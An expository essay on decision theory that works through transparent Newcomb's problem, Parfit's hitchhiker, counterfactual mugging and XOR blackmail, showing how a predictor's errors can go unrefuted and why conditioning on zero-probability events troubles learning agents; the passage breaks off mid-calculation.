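# Perfect Predictors, Predictions an Agent Cannot Prove Wrong, and the Zero-Probability Problem in Learning

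## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In it, a predictor forecasts what someone will choose and hands out money according to the forecast. Philosophers have since devised many similar puzzles. In some of them, the money depends on what the agent would do in a situation that the forecast may prevent it from ever reaching. Those cases are difficult for any agent that has to learn from experience, and the simplest of them is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

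In the original Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. The small one is transparent and holds $1,000. The large one is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor, which much of the literature calls Omega, predicted this choice and put the million in the large box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. Omega has since left, and nothing the agent does now will change the contents. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time. A perfect predictor is the limiting case, in which the prediction is never wrong.

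Whatever the large box contains, an agent who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than it would have had by taking only the large box. David Lewis, a committed two-boxer, rests his case on this counterfactual in *Why Aincha Rich* (1981). The case for one-boxing rests on average winnings. With a 99% predictor, one-boxers can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxers 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. One-boxing has the higher average whenever Omega's forecasts are right more than 50.05% of the time. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the dilemma as a clash between two principles, dominance (never pick an option that does worse whatever the facts are) and the maximisation of expected utility. The clash remains unresolved. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) works through realistic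 versions, in which a predictor examines each participant beforehand, and favours taking both.

### The transparent puzzle and its two forms

In this version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the variant to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the thousand as well. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the variant to a 2006 book by Gary Drescher.

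The rule for filling the large box now needs more care. Suppose Omega fills it if and only if Omega predicts that the agent will one-box, without specifying whether the agent sees the box full or empty. A contrary agent takes both boxes if it sees the large one full and only the large one if it sees it empty. Omega's prediction is then wrong whether or not it fills the box, so no predictor could be accurate about this agent, as both Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) point out. The problem is milder for an agent that one-boxes if the large box is full and two-boxes if it is empty. Either prediction would come true, so the rule does not determine which one Omega makes.

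One could simply ban contrary agents from the problem. MacDermott and colleagues prefer a different fix, which is to have Omega forecast the agent's response to one particular sight. There are two sights to pick from, and so two forms of the puzzle:

- In the full-box form, Omega fills the large box if and only if Omega predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.
- In the empty-box form, Omega leaves the large box empty if and only if Omega predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty.

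When people speak of "the transparent Newcomb problem" without qualification they usually mean the full-box form.

### Actions and policies

In both forms, Omega's forecast concerns the agent's policy rather than a single action. An action is what the agent does on one occasion, such as taking both boxes now. A policy specifies what the agent would do after each possible observation, including observations it never makes. With two possible observations and two possible responses, there are four policies. Each is written as two numbers, first how many boxes the agent takes if it sees that the large box is full, then how many it takes if it sees that the large box is empty. The contrary agent above is 2/1.

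Against a perfect predictor, the four policies fare as follows.

| Policy | On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Result in the full-box form | Result in the empty-box form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | takes the large box | takes the large box | box full, $1,000,000 | box full, $1,000,000 |
| 1/2 | takes the large box | takes both | box full, $1,000,000 | box empty, $1,000 |
| 2/1 | takes both | takes the large box | box empty, $0 | box full, $1,001,000 |
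| 2/2 | takes both | takes both | box empty, $1,000 | box empty, $1,000 |

In the full-box form, the large box contains the million only if the policy's first number is 1. Policies 1/1 and 1/2 do equally well because an agent following either one never sees the large box empty, so its plan for that case makes no difference. Policy 2/1 does worst. Omega foresees that the agent would take both boxes if the large one were full, so it leaves the large box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and leaves the thousand behind.

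The same policy is the best one available in the empty-box form. There Omega looks only at the second number, sees that the agent would take just the empty box and leave the $1,000, and fills the box. The agent then sees the million and takes both boxes, for a total of $1,001,000. It gets this money because it was willing to leave with nothing, though it never has to do so.

### What the decision theories recommend

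Causal decision theory directs an agent to pick the action with the best effects, and evidential decision theory to pick the action that would be the best news. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything. MacDermott and colleagues write the three as different expected values. With U for the payoff, D for the action and Obs for what the agent has seen, they come to:

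- causal: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
- evidential: E[U | D = d, Obs]
- updateless (causal version): E[U | do(policy = π)]

The "do" marks an intervention. The calculation fixes the action and ignores whatever would normally have led the agent to choose it, so the action provides no information about Omega's forecast.

A causal agent two-boxes whether the large box is opaque or transparent, since its choice cannot affect the contents. An evidential agent one-boxes when the box is opaque, because one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full. When the box is transparent, the agent can already see what is inside, so its choice provides no further evidence. If the box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the large one yields $1,000,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, it also takes both, for the $1,000. Both agents therefore have policy 2/2. Omega predicts this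 and leaves the large box empty, so each agent receives $1,000.

The gap is almost as wide with a 99% predictor. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that either agent averages $11,000, while an agent that has committed in advance to one-box if it sees the million averages $990,010. Either agent would accept such a commitment if offered it before the prediction. Greene takes the case to show that the evidential agent's large winnings in the original problem do not generalise.

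An updateless agent compares the rows of the table before it looks. In the full-box form it chooses 1/1 or 1/2, and when it then sees the million it leaves the thousand behind. MacDermott and colleagues argue that the agent needs both to choose a policy instead of an action and to refuse to condition on what it has seen. If it chooses a policy but first takes into account that the box is full, it again compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. They also find that the exact notion of dependence matters little in this problem. Updateless versions of causal and evidential theory both one-box, and so does functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal that an agent choose the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

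People can reach something like the updateless answer without this theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, himself a two-boxer, reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class reasoned evidentially. Instead, they thought that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the predictor will put the million in the box. After some discussion, many of them agreed that the same reasoning applies when both boxes are transparent.

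### Parfit's hitchhiker

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives an everyday version of the full-box form. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver around is a stranger. The man cannot pay now, so he promises the stranger a large reward on arrival if she drives him home. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. The driver can tell, and he spends the night in the desert.

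Parfit argues that the man cannot decide to keep the promise, even though deciding to would get him the ride. The man knows that he will break it once he is home, and he cannot decide to do something that he knows he will not do.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the hitchhiker will die without the ride, a loss they set at $1,000,000, and the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town. She detects lies with 99% accuracy and rescues only those she predicts will pay. With these amounts, the ride corresponds to the full box, and paying in town corresponds to leaving the small box behind. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* draws the same parallel, also on the condition that the hitchhiker values life at $1,000,000. Causal and evidential agents would see no gain in paying once they reached town, so the driver usually predicts that they won't pay and leaves them in the desert. The policy's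 second number has no counterpart in the hitchhiker problem, because a hitchhiker left in the desert has no further choice to make, whereas an agent facing an empty large box can still take or leave the $1,000.

Many people nevertheless want to pay the driver and also want to take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares put this down to framing. In one story the vivid thing is a pile of money within reach, in the other it is death, and cheating a rescuer feels like a moral wrong in a way that outwitting Omega does not. (Readers who go back to Parfit should know that his word "transparent" describes the man, whom others can read. Greene notes that several older discussions use the word in that sense.)

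### Conditional probability and the perfect predictor

The evidential agent's reasoning leans on conditional probability, and with a perfect predictor that is a delicate matter. The standard definition is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that also belongs to A, or P(A and B)/P(B). If B has probability zero, then so does "A and B", and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

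*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives a small model of this. The large box is full with probability ½, and Omega errs with probability ε, so an agent facing a full box takes both with probability ε. The event "the box is full and the agent takes both" then has probability ε/2. Conditional on that event, the agent receives $1,001,000 with probability (ε/2)/(ε/2) = 1. This result holds for any positive ε, however small, but at ε = 0 the ratio becomes 0/0 and the conditional probability is undefined. The model therefore requires ε > 0, since every action must have nonzero probability.

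Other treatments also avoid conditioning on an event of probability zero. Arbital gives Omega a small chance of error so that an agent who sees a full box and considers taking both does not have to condition on "a visible impossibility". Yudkowsky and Soares add a proviso to the evidential formula that it skips actions of probability zero. If Omega is perfect and the box is full, this proviso rules out two-boxing, and the evidential agent one-boxes because it has no other action left to evaluate. The usual verdict that the agent takes both boxes, and so ends up with $1,000, depends on the predictor having a tiny but nonzero error rate.

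### Environments that depend on the policy

Theories of learning normally describe the agent's surroundings as an environment, a function that takes the history so far, an alternating sequence of actions and observations, and returns probabilities for the next observation. Omega does not fit this description. Every agent has the same empty history when it first looks at the large box, because it has not yet done anything, but some agents find the box full and others find it empty.

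The remedy is to give the function a second input. A policy-dependent environment takes a policy π and a history h and returns a probability distribution ν(π, h) over the next observation. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of probability distributions, works with environments of this kind. The essay *belief functions and decision theory*, which a researcher writing as Diffractor posted in 2020, treats policies there as deterministic: each history that calls for a decision leads to one definite action. For the full-box form with a perfect predictor, the first step is

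ν(1/1, start) = ν(1/2, start) = "full"

ν(2/1, start) = ν(2/2, start) = "empty"

each with probability 1. After the agent acts, the next observation is the payout, which follows from the contents of the boxes and the number taken.

Comparing policies 1/2 and 2/2 shows how this problem differs from an ordinary environment. An agent with policy 2/2 only ever sees an empty box, and takes both boxes. An agent with policy 1/2 would do the same if it saw an empty box. In an ordinary environment, two policies that agree on everything one of them ever encounters must produce the same observations and the same payoff. Here their payoffs differ by $999,000, entirely because of how the 2/2 agent would respond to a full box. That agent never sees a full box, so a wrong forecast of its response may go undetected.

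## How a wrong prediction can escape refutation

In the full-box form, an agent with policy 1/2 (one box if the large one is full, both if it is empty) receives $1,000,000 if Omega forecasts its policy correctly. Suppose that Omega makes a mistake and forecasts 2/2 instead. The round then goes like this:

1. Omega expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the large one full, so it leaves the large box empty.
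2. The agent arrives and sees the empty box.
3. Following its policy, the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.
4. Omega had also forecast that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, so the agent's behaviour agrees with the forecast.

Omega was wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, and the error cost the agent $999,000. An accurate forecast of a 2/2 agent would have led to the same history, in which the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Such an error is an unrefuted misprediction, a wrong forecast of the agent's policy that none of the agent's actual actions contradict. Repeating the game doesn't reveal the error. If Omega makes the same forecast in a thousand rounds, every round has the same history, and the agent forgoes $999 million in total.

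### The sixteen combinations

The agent could have any of four policies, and Omega could forecast any of the four. In each combination, the forecast determines whether the large box is full, and the agent's true policy determines what it does next. A forecast is refuted if the agent's action differs from the one Omega forecast for what the agent sees. A forecast is harmful if the agent receives less than it would have under an accurate one.

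| True policy | Omega forecasts 1/1 (box full) | Omega forecasts 1/2 (box full) | Omega forecasts 2/1 (box empty) | Omega forecasts 2/2 (box empty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | correct, $1,000,000 | wrong but harmless, $1,000,000 | wrong, harmful and unrefuted, $0 | refuted, $0 |
| 1/2 | wrong but harmless, $1,000,000 | correct, $1,000,000 | refuted, $1,000 | wrong, harmful and unrefuted, $1,000 |
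| 2/1 | refuted, $1,001,000 | refuted, $1,001,000 | correct, $0 | refuted, $0 |
| 2/2 | refuted, $1,001,000 | refuted, $1,001,000 | refuted, $1,000 | correct, $1,000 |

Four of the sixteen forecasts are correct, and the agent's behaviour refutes eight. Two are wrong but harmless, because agents with policies 1/1 and 1/2 both find the box full and take it, even if Omega confuses one policy with the other. The remaining two errors cost the agent a large sum, and its behaviour never contradicts them. One is the case above, and in the other, Omega mistakes an agent with policy 1/1 for one with policy 2/1. The agent finds the large box empty, takes only that box as Omega predicted, and leaves with nothing instead of a million.

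The pattern arises because each round tests only one of the forecast's two numbers. The agent's action tests the first number if the box is full and the second if it is empty. Omega fills the box when the first number is 1 and leaves it empty when that number is 2, so a first number of 1 is always tested and a first number of 2 never is.

This is why the bottom two rows contain no hidden errors. If Omega wrongly predicts that a two-boxer will leave the thousand dollars behind, it fills the box and the agent takes both, which reveals the mistake and leaves the agent a million dollars richer than a correct prediction would have. Hidden errors occur only with agents who would have left the thousand behind, and these are the only agents for whom Omega is supposed to fill the box.

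An agent can still prove Omega wrong if Omega also mispredicts the second number. If Omega forecasts 2/2 for an agent whose policy is 1/1, the agent takes only the empty box where Omega expected it to take both. This refutes the second number, which has no effect on the money. The agent lost its million because the first number was wrong, and its behaviour provides no evidence about that number. The rule for filling the box requires only the first number, so an Omega that forecast nothing else could leave the box empty for every agent it met, and no agent could contradict it.

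### Knowing that the forecast is wrong, and showing it

The agent may well know that Omega has made a mistake. The agent knows the rule for filling the box, so when it sees an empty box, it can infer that Omega expects it to take both boxes on seeing a full one. If it also knows its own policy, and that policy starts with a 1, it can conclude that the prediction is wrong.

Showing this to anyone is harder. To contradict the first number, the agent would have to see the million and leave the thousand behind, but the million isn't there, so it can show only what it does when the box is empty. Omega leaves the box empty under both forecasts, 2/1 and 2/2, so the agent can't tell which one Omega made. Of these forecasts, taking both boxes fits only 2/2, and taking only the empty box, which costs the agent $1,000, fits only 2/1. An Omega with any skill at forecasting second numbers will have made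 the forecast that fits the agent's choice.

The agent's private knowledge is also less secure than it appears. Before it looks, the agent may believe that Omega is never wrong, that Omega follows the rule, and that it would take only the large box if it saw that the box was full. After it sees the empty box, it has to give up one of these beliefs. An agent that can inspect its own program can keep the third belief. A person who has never seen a million dollars in front of them, and who has watched Omega go a thousand rounds without an apparent error, might more reasonably suspect that their resolve is weaker than they thought.

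An outsider is worse off than the agent, because they can't tell from the complete record, including Omega's written forecast of 2/2, whether the forecast was right. The record is the same whether the agent's policy is 2/2, which makes Omega right, or 1/2, which makes Omega wrong. Omega can't tell from the record either. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP (2021), observed that a predictor who wrongly expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty will never find out what the agent would have done with a full one. To tell the two policies apart, someone would have to read the agent's program or present it with a full box despite the forecast.

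Even a perfect record is therefore weak evidence that Omega can predict anything. Suppose Omega has no predictive ability, forecasts 2/2 for everyone and never fills the large box. Anyone who sees that the large box is empty and takes both will confirm the forecast. Most people presumably would, since the alternative is to leave with nothing, but many of them might have taken only the large box if they had seen the million in it. The forecast would be wrong for all of those people, but no one could observe the errors. The same strategy would fail in the original Newcomb's problem, where the first person to take only the opaque box would prove the forecast wrong.

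### Why it does not help to assume that Omega is perfect

The puzzle stipulates that Omega is never wrong, so twelve of the sixteen combinations don't occur. Only some agents that accept this stipulation can ignore those combinations. An agent that starts out with a policy-dependent environment never has to consider a false forecast, because that environment already ties the contents of the box to the agent's true policy.

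In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, a hypothesis usually describes what the agent will observe after each of its actions. As Vanessa Kosoy, who originated infra-Bayesianism, explained on AXRP, "Omega will predict what I do" is not a legitimate hypothesis of this kind, because it refers to the agent's own policy. Kosoy's agent therefore has to leave open what Omega has predicted. Omega may have made any prediction, and it acts on that prediction until the agent's behaviour tests it.

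In the transparent puzzle, this gives the agent four ordinary environments to consider, one for each possible forecast. In the environment with forecast 2/2, for example, the large box is empty and the agent gets $1,000 if it takes both boxes. The forecast in each environment is fixed, whichever agent walks in. Whether it is true depends on the agent as well as the environment, so no single environment can specify that Omega is perfect.

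The agent can assume that Omega is perfect only when it carries out the test. If its action would contradict the forecast in some environment, it can rule out that combination, since this could not happen with a perfect predictor. Kosoy points out that this is consistent with everything the agent will ever observe, because it never sees a good predictor's forecast fail. This procedure removes the eight refuted combinations from the table. It leaves the four correct ones and the four errors that the agent's behaviour never contradicts.

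The agent has, in effect, assumed that nobody will ever catch Omega in a mistake, which is weaker than assuming that Omega makes none. The difference matters only for some policies. For an agent with policy 2/2, the only remaining possibility is that Omega predicts correctly and the agent gets $1,000. For an agent with policy 1/2, three possibilities remain. The agent gets $1,000,000 in two of them, but in the third Omega mistakes it for a 2/2 agent and it gets only $1,000. An agent with policy 1/1 gets nothing in the corresponding third case. So the assumption doesn't guarantee that an agent disposed to leave the $1,000 behind will ever get the $1,000,000.

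### The opaque box and the empty-box form

In the original Newcomb's problem, every wrong prediction is refuted in the round in which Omega makes it. The agent learns nothing about the forecast before it chooses, so it has only two policies, and it makes the same choice whatever Omega has forecast. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent will take both boxes, the agent takes only the opaque box and finds it empty, which shows that the forecast was wrong. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent will take one box, the agent takes both and collects $1,001,000, which also contradicts the forecast. An agent that rules out refuted forecasts is therefore left with only the correct ones, so for this puzzle it makes no difference whether Omega is always right or merely never proved wrong.

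The empty-box form of the transparent puzzle is more interesting, because some errors do go unrefuted there. The contents of the large box now depend on the second number of the forecast. Going through the sixteen combinations again gives the same totals for correct and refuted forecasts, four and eight. The other four are these:

| True policy | Forecast | What the agent gets | What an accurate forecast would have given it |
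|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 1/2 | 2/2 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2/2 | 2/1 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| 2/2 | 1/2 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

None of the four leaves the agent worse off, and two make it far richer. The best policy in this form, 2/1, is missing from the "True policy" column because an agent that follows it refutes every wrong forecast. If Omega forecasts 2/2 or 1/2, it leaves the box empty and expects the agent to take both boxes, but the agent takes only the empty one. If Omega forecasts 1/1, it expects the agent to take one box, but the agent sees the million and takes both.

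Kosoy gave the same explanation on AXRP. If an agent has decided to one-box when it sees an empty box, doing so would falsify Omega's prediction, so Omega is not allowed to show it an empty box. She added that in this form, situations the agent never reaches can still affect it, but "only in one direction". As the table shows, an agent with policy 2/2 might receive the million through a mistake that nobody can detect, but no agent can lose money that way. This kind of luck does not harm an agent that wants to be sure of a good result.

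### Counterfactual mugging

In two other puzzles, chance helps determine whether a wrong prediction is exposed. *Counterfactual Mugging* describes an Omega that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent who would pay averages ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while one who would refuse averages nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, paying looks like giving away $100.

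Suppose Omega wrongly predicts that an agent who would pay will refuse. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing because of this error, and the round looks just like one in which Omega correctly predicted a refusal. If it lands tails, Omega asks for the money and the agent pays, which refutes the prediction. Omega asks on tails regardless of its prediction, so a false prediction can't prevent the agent from reaching the situation that would refute it.

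Each round therefore gives the agent an even chance of proving Omega wrong, so the same mistake has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten rounds. In the full-box form of the transparent puzzle, by contrast, the forecast 2/2 for a 1/2 agent survives any number of rounds with probability 1.

### XOR blackmail

XOR blackmail takes its name from "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. An agent's house may have termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A predictor finds out whether it does, forecasts how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000, and sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

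- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay.
- The house has termites, and the agent won't pay.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. With an accurate predictor, an agent who would refuse loses $10,000 on average, all of it to termites. An agent who would pay loses the same amount to termites, but it also gets the letter whenever the house is sound. It therefore pays $1,000 in 99% of cases and loses $10,990 on average. Paying is a mistake, but evidential decision theory recommends it because, once the letter has arrived, an agent who pays can infer that it has no termites and one who refuses can infer that it does. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the evidential agent pays even if it has perfect knowledge of itself. Their functional agent, Fiona, refuses. If she has termites and has received the letter, and is asked what would have happened had she paid, she answers that the predictor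 would have foreseen the payment and would not have sent the letter.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) contains an earlier version with higher stakes. An agent that invests money faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can read its source code uses the same kind of message to demand $100 million. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

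If the predictor in the termite case mistakes a refuser for a payer, it sends the letter whenever the house is sound, which is 99% of the time. The agent refuses, an inspection finds no termites, and both statements in the letter are false. The error stays hidden for that round only in the other 1% of cases, when the house has termites and no letter comes. The error doesn't cost the agent anything, since a refuser loses $10,000 on average whether or not it gets a letter.

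The opposite error is harder to detect. If the predictor mistakes a payer for a refuser, it sends a letter only when the house has termites, so the agent has a 1% chance per round of refuting the prediction. This error lowers the agent's average loss from $10,990 to $10,010, because the agent no longer receives the demand when its house is sound. The error costs the agent money only when the house has termites, because it then gets the letter and pays the $1,000 on top of the damage. That payment also proves the predictor wrong.

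### Diffractor's rule

In many of these puzzles, the agent is asked to accept a loss in some situation because an accurate predictor will respond to its willingness to do so. Diffractor's rule of thumb is that a perfect predictor causes trouble if the agent accepts the loss to make a good situation possible, but not if it does so to make a bad situation impossible.

An agent can prove a prediction wrong only if she ends up in the situation it is about, and the prediction itself can determine whether she does. Consider a shopkeeper who would prosecute any thief, even over goods worth less than the legal fees. If thieves predict this, they stay away and she never has to pay the fees. A thief who wrongly expects her not to prosecute steals something, and she proves him wrong by prosecuting. Now consider a borrower who would repay a loan even if nobody could force him to. A lender who predicts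 this will lend to him, but one who wrongly expects him to default turns him away, so he never gets the chance to show that he would have repaid.

The empty-box form resembles the shopkeeper's case. The agent is willing to give up $1,000 so that it never faces an empty box, but it will face one if Omega misjudges it. XOR blackmail also resembles the shopkeeper's case, since the agent refuses to pay in order to keep the letter from coming. The full-box form resembles the borrower's case, because the agent gives up the $1,000 beside the full box so that the box will be full.

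Parfit's hitchhiker is also like the borrower, and with a perfect driver the problem is slightly worse than in the transparent puzzle. An Omega that mispredicts the first number of a policy may still be exposed if it also mispredicts the second, but the driver has only one number to predict.

The rule's wording fits counterfactual mugging and the original Newcomb's problem less well, although Diffractor counts both among the harmless cases. Paying Omega $100 on tails improves what happens on heads but doesn't change the probability of tails. In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent always gets to choose, and its choice concerns the contents of a box it can't see. These two puzzles are harmless because the situation that tests the forecast arises whatever the predictor believes, always in Newcomb's problem and half the time in counterfactual mugging. For puzzles that the rule doesn't clearly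 cover, one can ask whether a false and harmful forecast would also keep the agent out of every situation where it would act differently from the forecast. A later section turns that question into a formal condition.

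## Why learning by conditioning breaks down

Most theories of rational learning rely on conditioning. An agent starts with probabilities for the ways the world might be, and after each observation it replaces them with probabilities conditional on what it saw. An evidential agent also conditions on each action it might take, to compare them. Neither calculation works on an event of probability zero. In the full-box form of the transparent puzzle, the million depends on what the agent would do with a full box. If Omega is a perfect predictor, no agent ever sees a full box and takes both boxes.

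### The value of an act that never happens

Suppose an evidential agent sees that the large box is full. It needs to compare the average payoff given that it sees a full box and takes only that box with the average payoff given that it sees a full box and takes both. If Omega is perfect, the second average is 0/0.

This is true even if the agent is quite unsure of its own policy. Suppose it gives each of the four policies probability ¼. A perfect Omega fills the large box only for policies 1/1 and 1/2, and under both of these the agent takes only that box when it is full. The possible combinations of what the agent sees and does are then as follows.

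| What the agent sees | Takes only the large box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| large box full | probability ½, value $1,000,000 | probability 0, value 0/0 |
| large box empty | probability ¼, value $0 | probability ¼, value $1,000 |

If the agent had different beliefs about its own policy, the fractions would change but the zero would not. Kosoy has remarked that evidential theory is undefined in the transparent puzzle with a perfect predictor, because an agent that sees a full box gives two-boxing probability zero and so cannot condition on it.

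In the empty-box form, the event with probability zero is instead seeing an empty box and taking only that one, because Omega leaves the box empty only for agents that would then take both. Conditioning therefore gives an agent that sees an empty box no value for leaving the thousand behind, even though the best policy, 2/1, requires that action.

Yudkowsky and Soares's proviso, which skips any act with probability zero, happens to work in the full-box form. In the empty-box form, it rules out one-boxing when the agent sees an empty box. The agent therefore takes both boxes, Omega predicts this and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,001,000. The proviso keeps only the act Omega predicted, whether or not that act is part of a good policy.

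Even without a predictor, an action can have probability zero because of what the agent knows about itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, so an accurate enough description of the world gives every other action probability zero, and the agent cannot evaluate any of them. Making the agent artificially unsure of its own choice makes the conditional probabilities defined again, but they may be the wrong quantities for choosing an action. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take a bad action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been damaged and ought to pay to have itself reset, so the best action looks worse than it is.

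### Agents that predict their own actions

Some recent theories place the agent inside the world it predicts. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents whose hypotheses are whole "universes", each generating both the agent's actions and its perceptions. Such an agent learns about its surroundings from its own behaviour. For instance, if it cooperates in a game against a copy of itself, it raises the probability it assigns to the copy cooperating too.

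To choose a policy, this agent replaces its predictions of its own actions with a candidate policy, but keeps the model's predictions of what it would perceive after each action. If the policy calls for an action that the model gave probability zero, there is no such prediction. Meulemans and colleagues therefore assume "a grain of uncertainty", meaning that every finite history has positive probability. This assumption is easy to satisfy, because including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough.

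In the transparent puzzle, though, the choice of that extra universe can determine what the agent does. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it faces a perfect Omega, but assigns a probability of one in a million to a universe of pure chance. It sees a full box and considers taking both. This never happens with a perfect Omega, so conditioning on it moves all of the probability to the universe of pure chance. If the four possible payouts ($0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000) are equally likely there, taking both boxes has an expected value of $500,500, so the agent takes only the large one. Suppose instead that in the extra universe only the agent's actions are random, and the boxes pay what they visibly contain. Taking both is then worth $1,001,000, so the agent would take both, and Omega therefore leaves the box empty. A probability of one in a billion would give the same two results,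 because the extra universe's initial probability cancels out of the conditional probability.

The similar requirement in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* is stricter, because it applies to every action in every possible hidden state of the world. If the hidden state includes what Omega put in the box, two-boxing must have a nonzero probability even when the box is full. This excludes the hard case, in which Omega is a perfect predictor. Conditioning on a complete policy instead of a single action creates another zero-probability problem. If each of an agent's choices has probability ½, any particular sequence of n choices has probability (½)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The theory therefore gives its agents a finite lifetime.

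An agent can also predict badly when it gives every possible history a positive probability. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and favours the simple ones. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its environment. Its starting distribution gives every finite history some probability, so the agent never divides by zero. In a trivial environment that repeats each action back to the agent, there are some sequences of actions for which the probability its model gives to all the correct responses up to that point falls towards zero. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. Rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities add up to one lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

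Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, asks what happens when a self-predicting agent reads its own source code. Presumably it becomes nearly certain of what it will do. Its probabilities for the other actions stay above zero, so the ratios are still defined, but learning may make those probabilities extremely low. Wyeth leaves the consequences as an open problem.

### Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well

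Suppose the agent has a defined value for every act and only has to find out which world it is in. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability it assigned to what the agent observed, then rescales the results to sum to one. One hypothesis becomes more probable relative to another only if it assigned the observations a higher probability than the other did.

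Take an agent with policy 2/2 that considers two hypotheses, each with prior probability ½. Either Omega responds to the agent's policy, or the large box is always empty. The agent plays 100 rounds and finds the box empty every time. Under the second hypothesis this was certain. It was also certain under the first, because a perfect Omega never fills the box for a 2/2 agent. So

P(Omega responds | 100 empty boxes) = (½ × 1¹⁰⁰) / (½ × 1¹⁰⁰ + ½ × 1¹⁰⁰) = ½

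A million more rounds would leave the answer at ½. By comparison, someone who starts out thinking a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and then sees 100 heads in a row, ends up with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 that it is two-headed.

Policy 1/2 would earn $1,000,000 a round if Omega responds, and the same $1,000 as before if the box is always empty. An agent that compared whole policies would therefore switch to 1/2 at once, since it averages $500,500 a round and 2/2 only $1,000. But the agent would switch because of its prior, and the 100 rounds would not have affected its decision.

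With less favorable priors, the agent keeps its 2/2 policy. Suppose it also considers a third hypothesis, in which the large box is always empty and a rival of Omega's punishes any agent that would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing a full box. The rival does this by removing the $1,000 from the small box in that round and every later one. A 2/2 agent never provokes the rival, so this hypothesis also gives probability 1 to 100 empty boxes and 100 payments of $1,000. Suppose the agent assigns 60% to the rival, 0.05% to a responsive Omega, and the rest to a permanently empty box with no rival. Switching to 1/2 would gain an average of 0.0005 × $999,000 = $499.50 a round and lose an average of 0.6 × $1,000 = $600, so the agent doesn't switch. If Omega is in fact filling the boxes, the agent forgoes $999,000 every round, and its probabilities never change because all three hypotheses predict exactly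 what it sees.

The puzzle shares this difficulty with any problem in which the agent fears a trap. Wyeth gives an example that Diffractor suggested. An agent wants to cross from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but it is not sure that once in the water it would choose to swim rather than sink. So it stays on land and never finds out that it would have swum.

The swimmer could settle the question by jumping in, but no action settles it for an agent facing an empty box, because whatever the agent does there tests only the second number of its policy. To test whether Omega responds, the agent has to change what it would do with a full box, and must do so before Omega makes the forecast. Ordinary exploration, in which an agent occasionally tries something new in the situations it meets, doesn't do this unless Omega takes into account what the agent might try in situations it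 hasn't met.

### Seeing the impossible

A 2/2 agent that believes in a perfect Omega expects never to see the million. Suppose that it does. Before this round it gave probability 99.9% to Omega and the remaining 0.1% to a hypothesis on which someone fills the box at random, about once in a million rounds. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood of a full box:

- perfect Omega: 0.999 × 0 = 0
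- random filling: 0.001 × 0.000001 = 0.000000001

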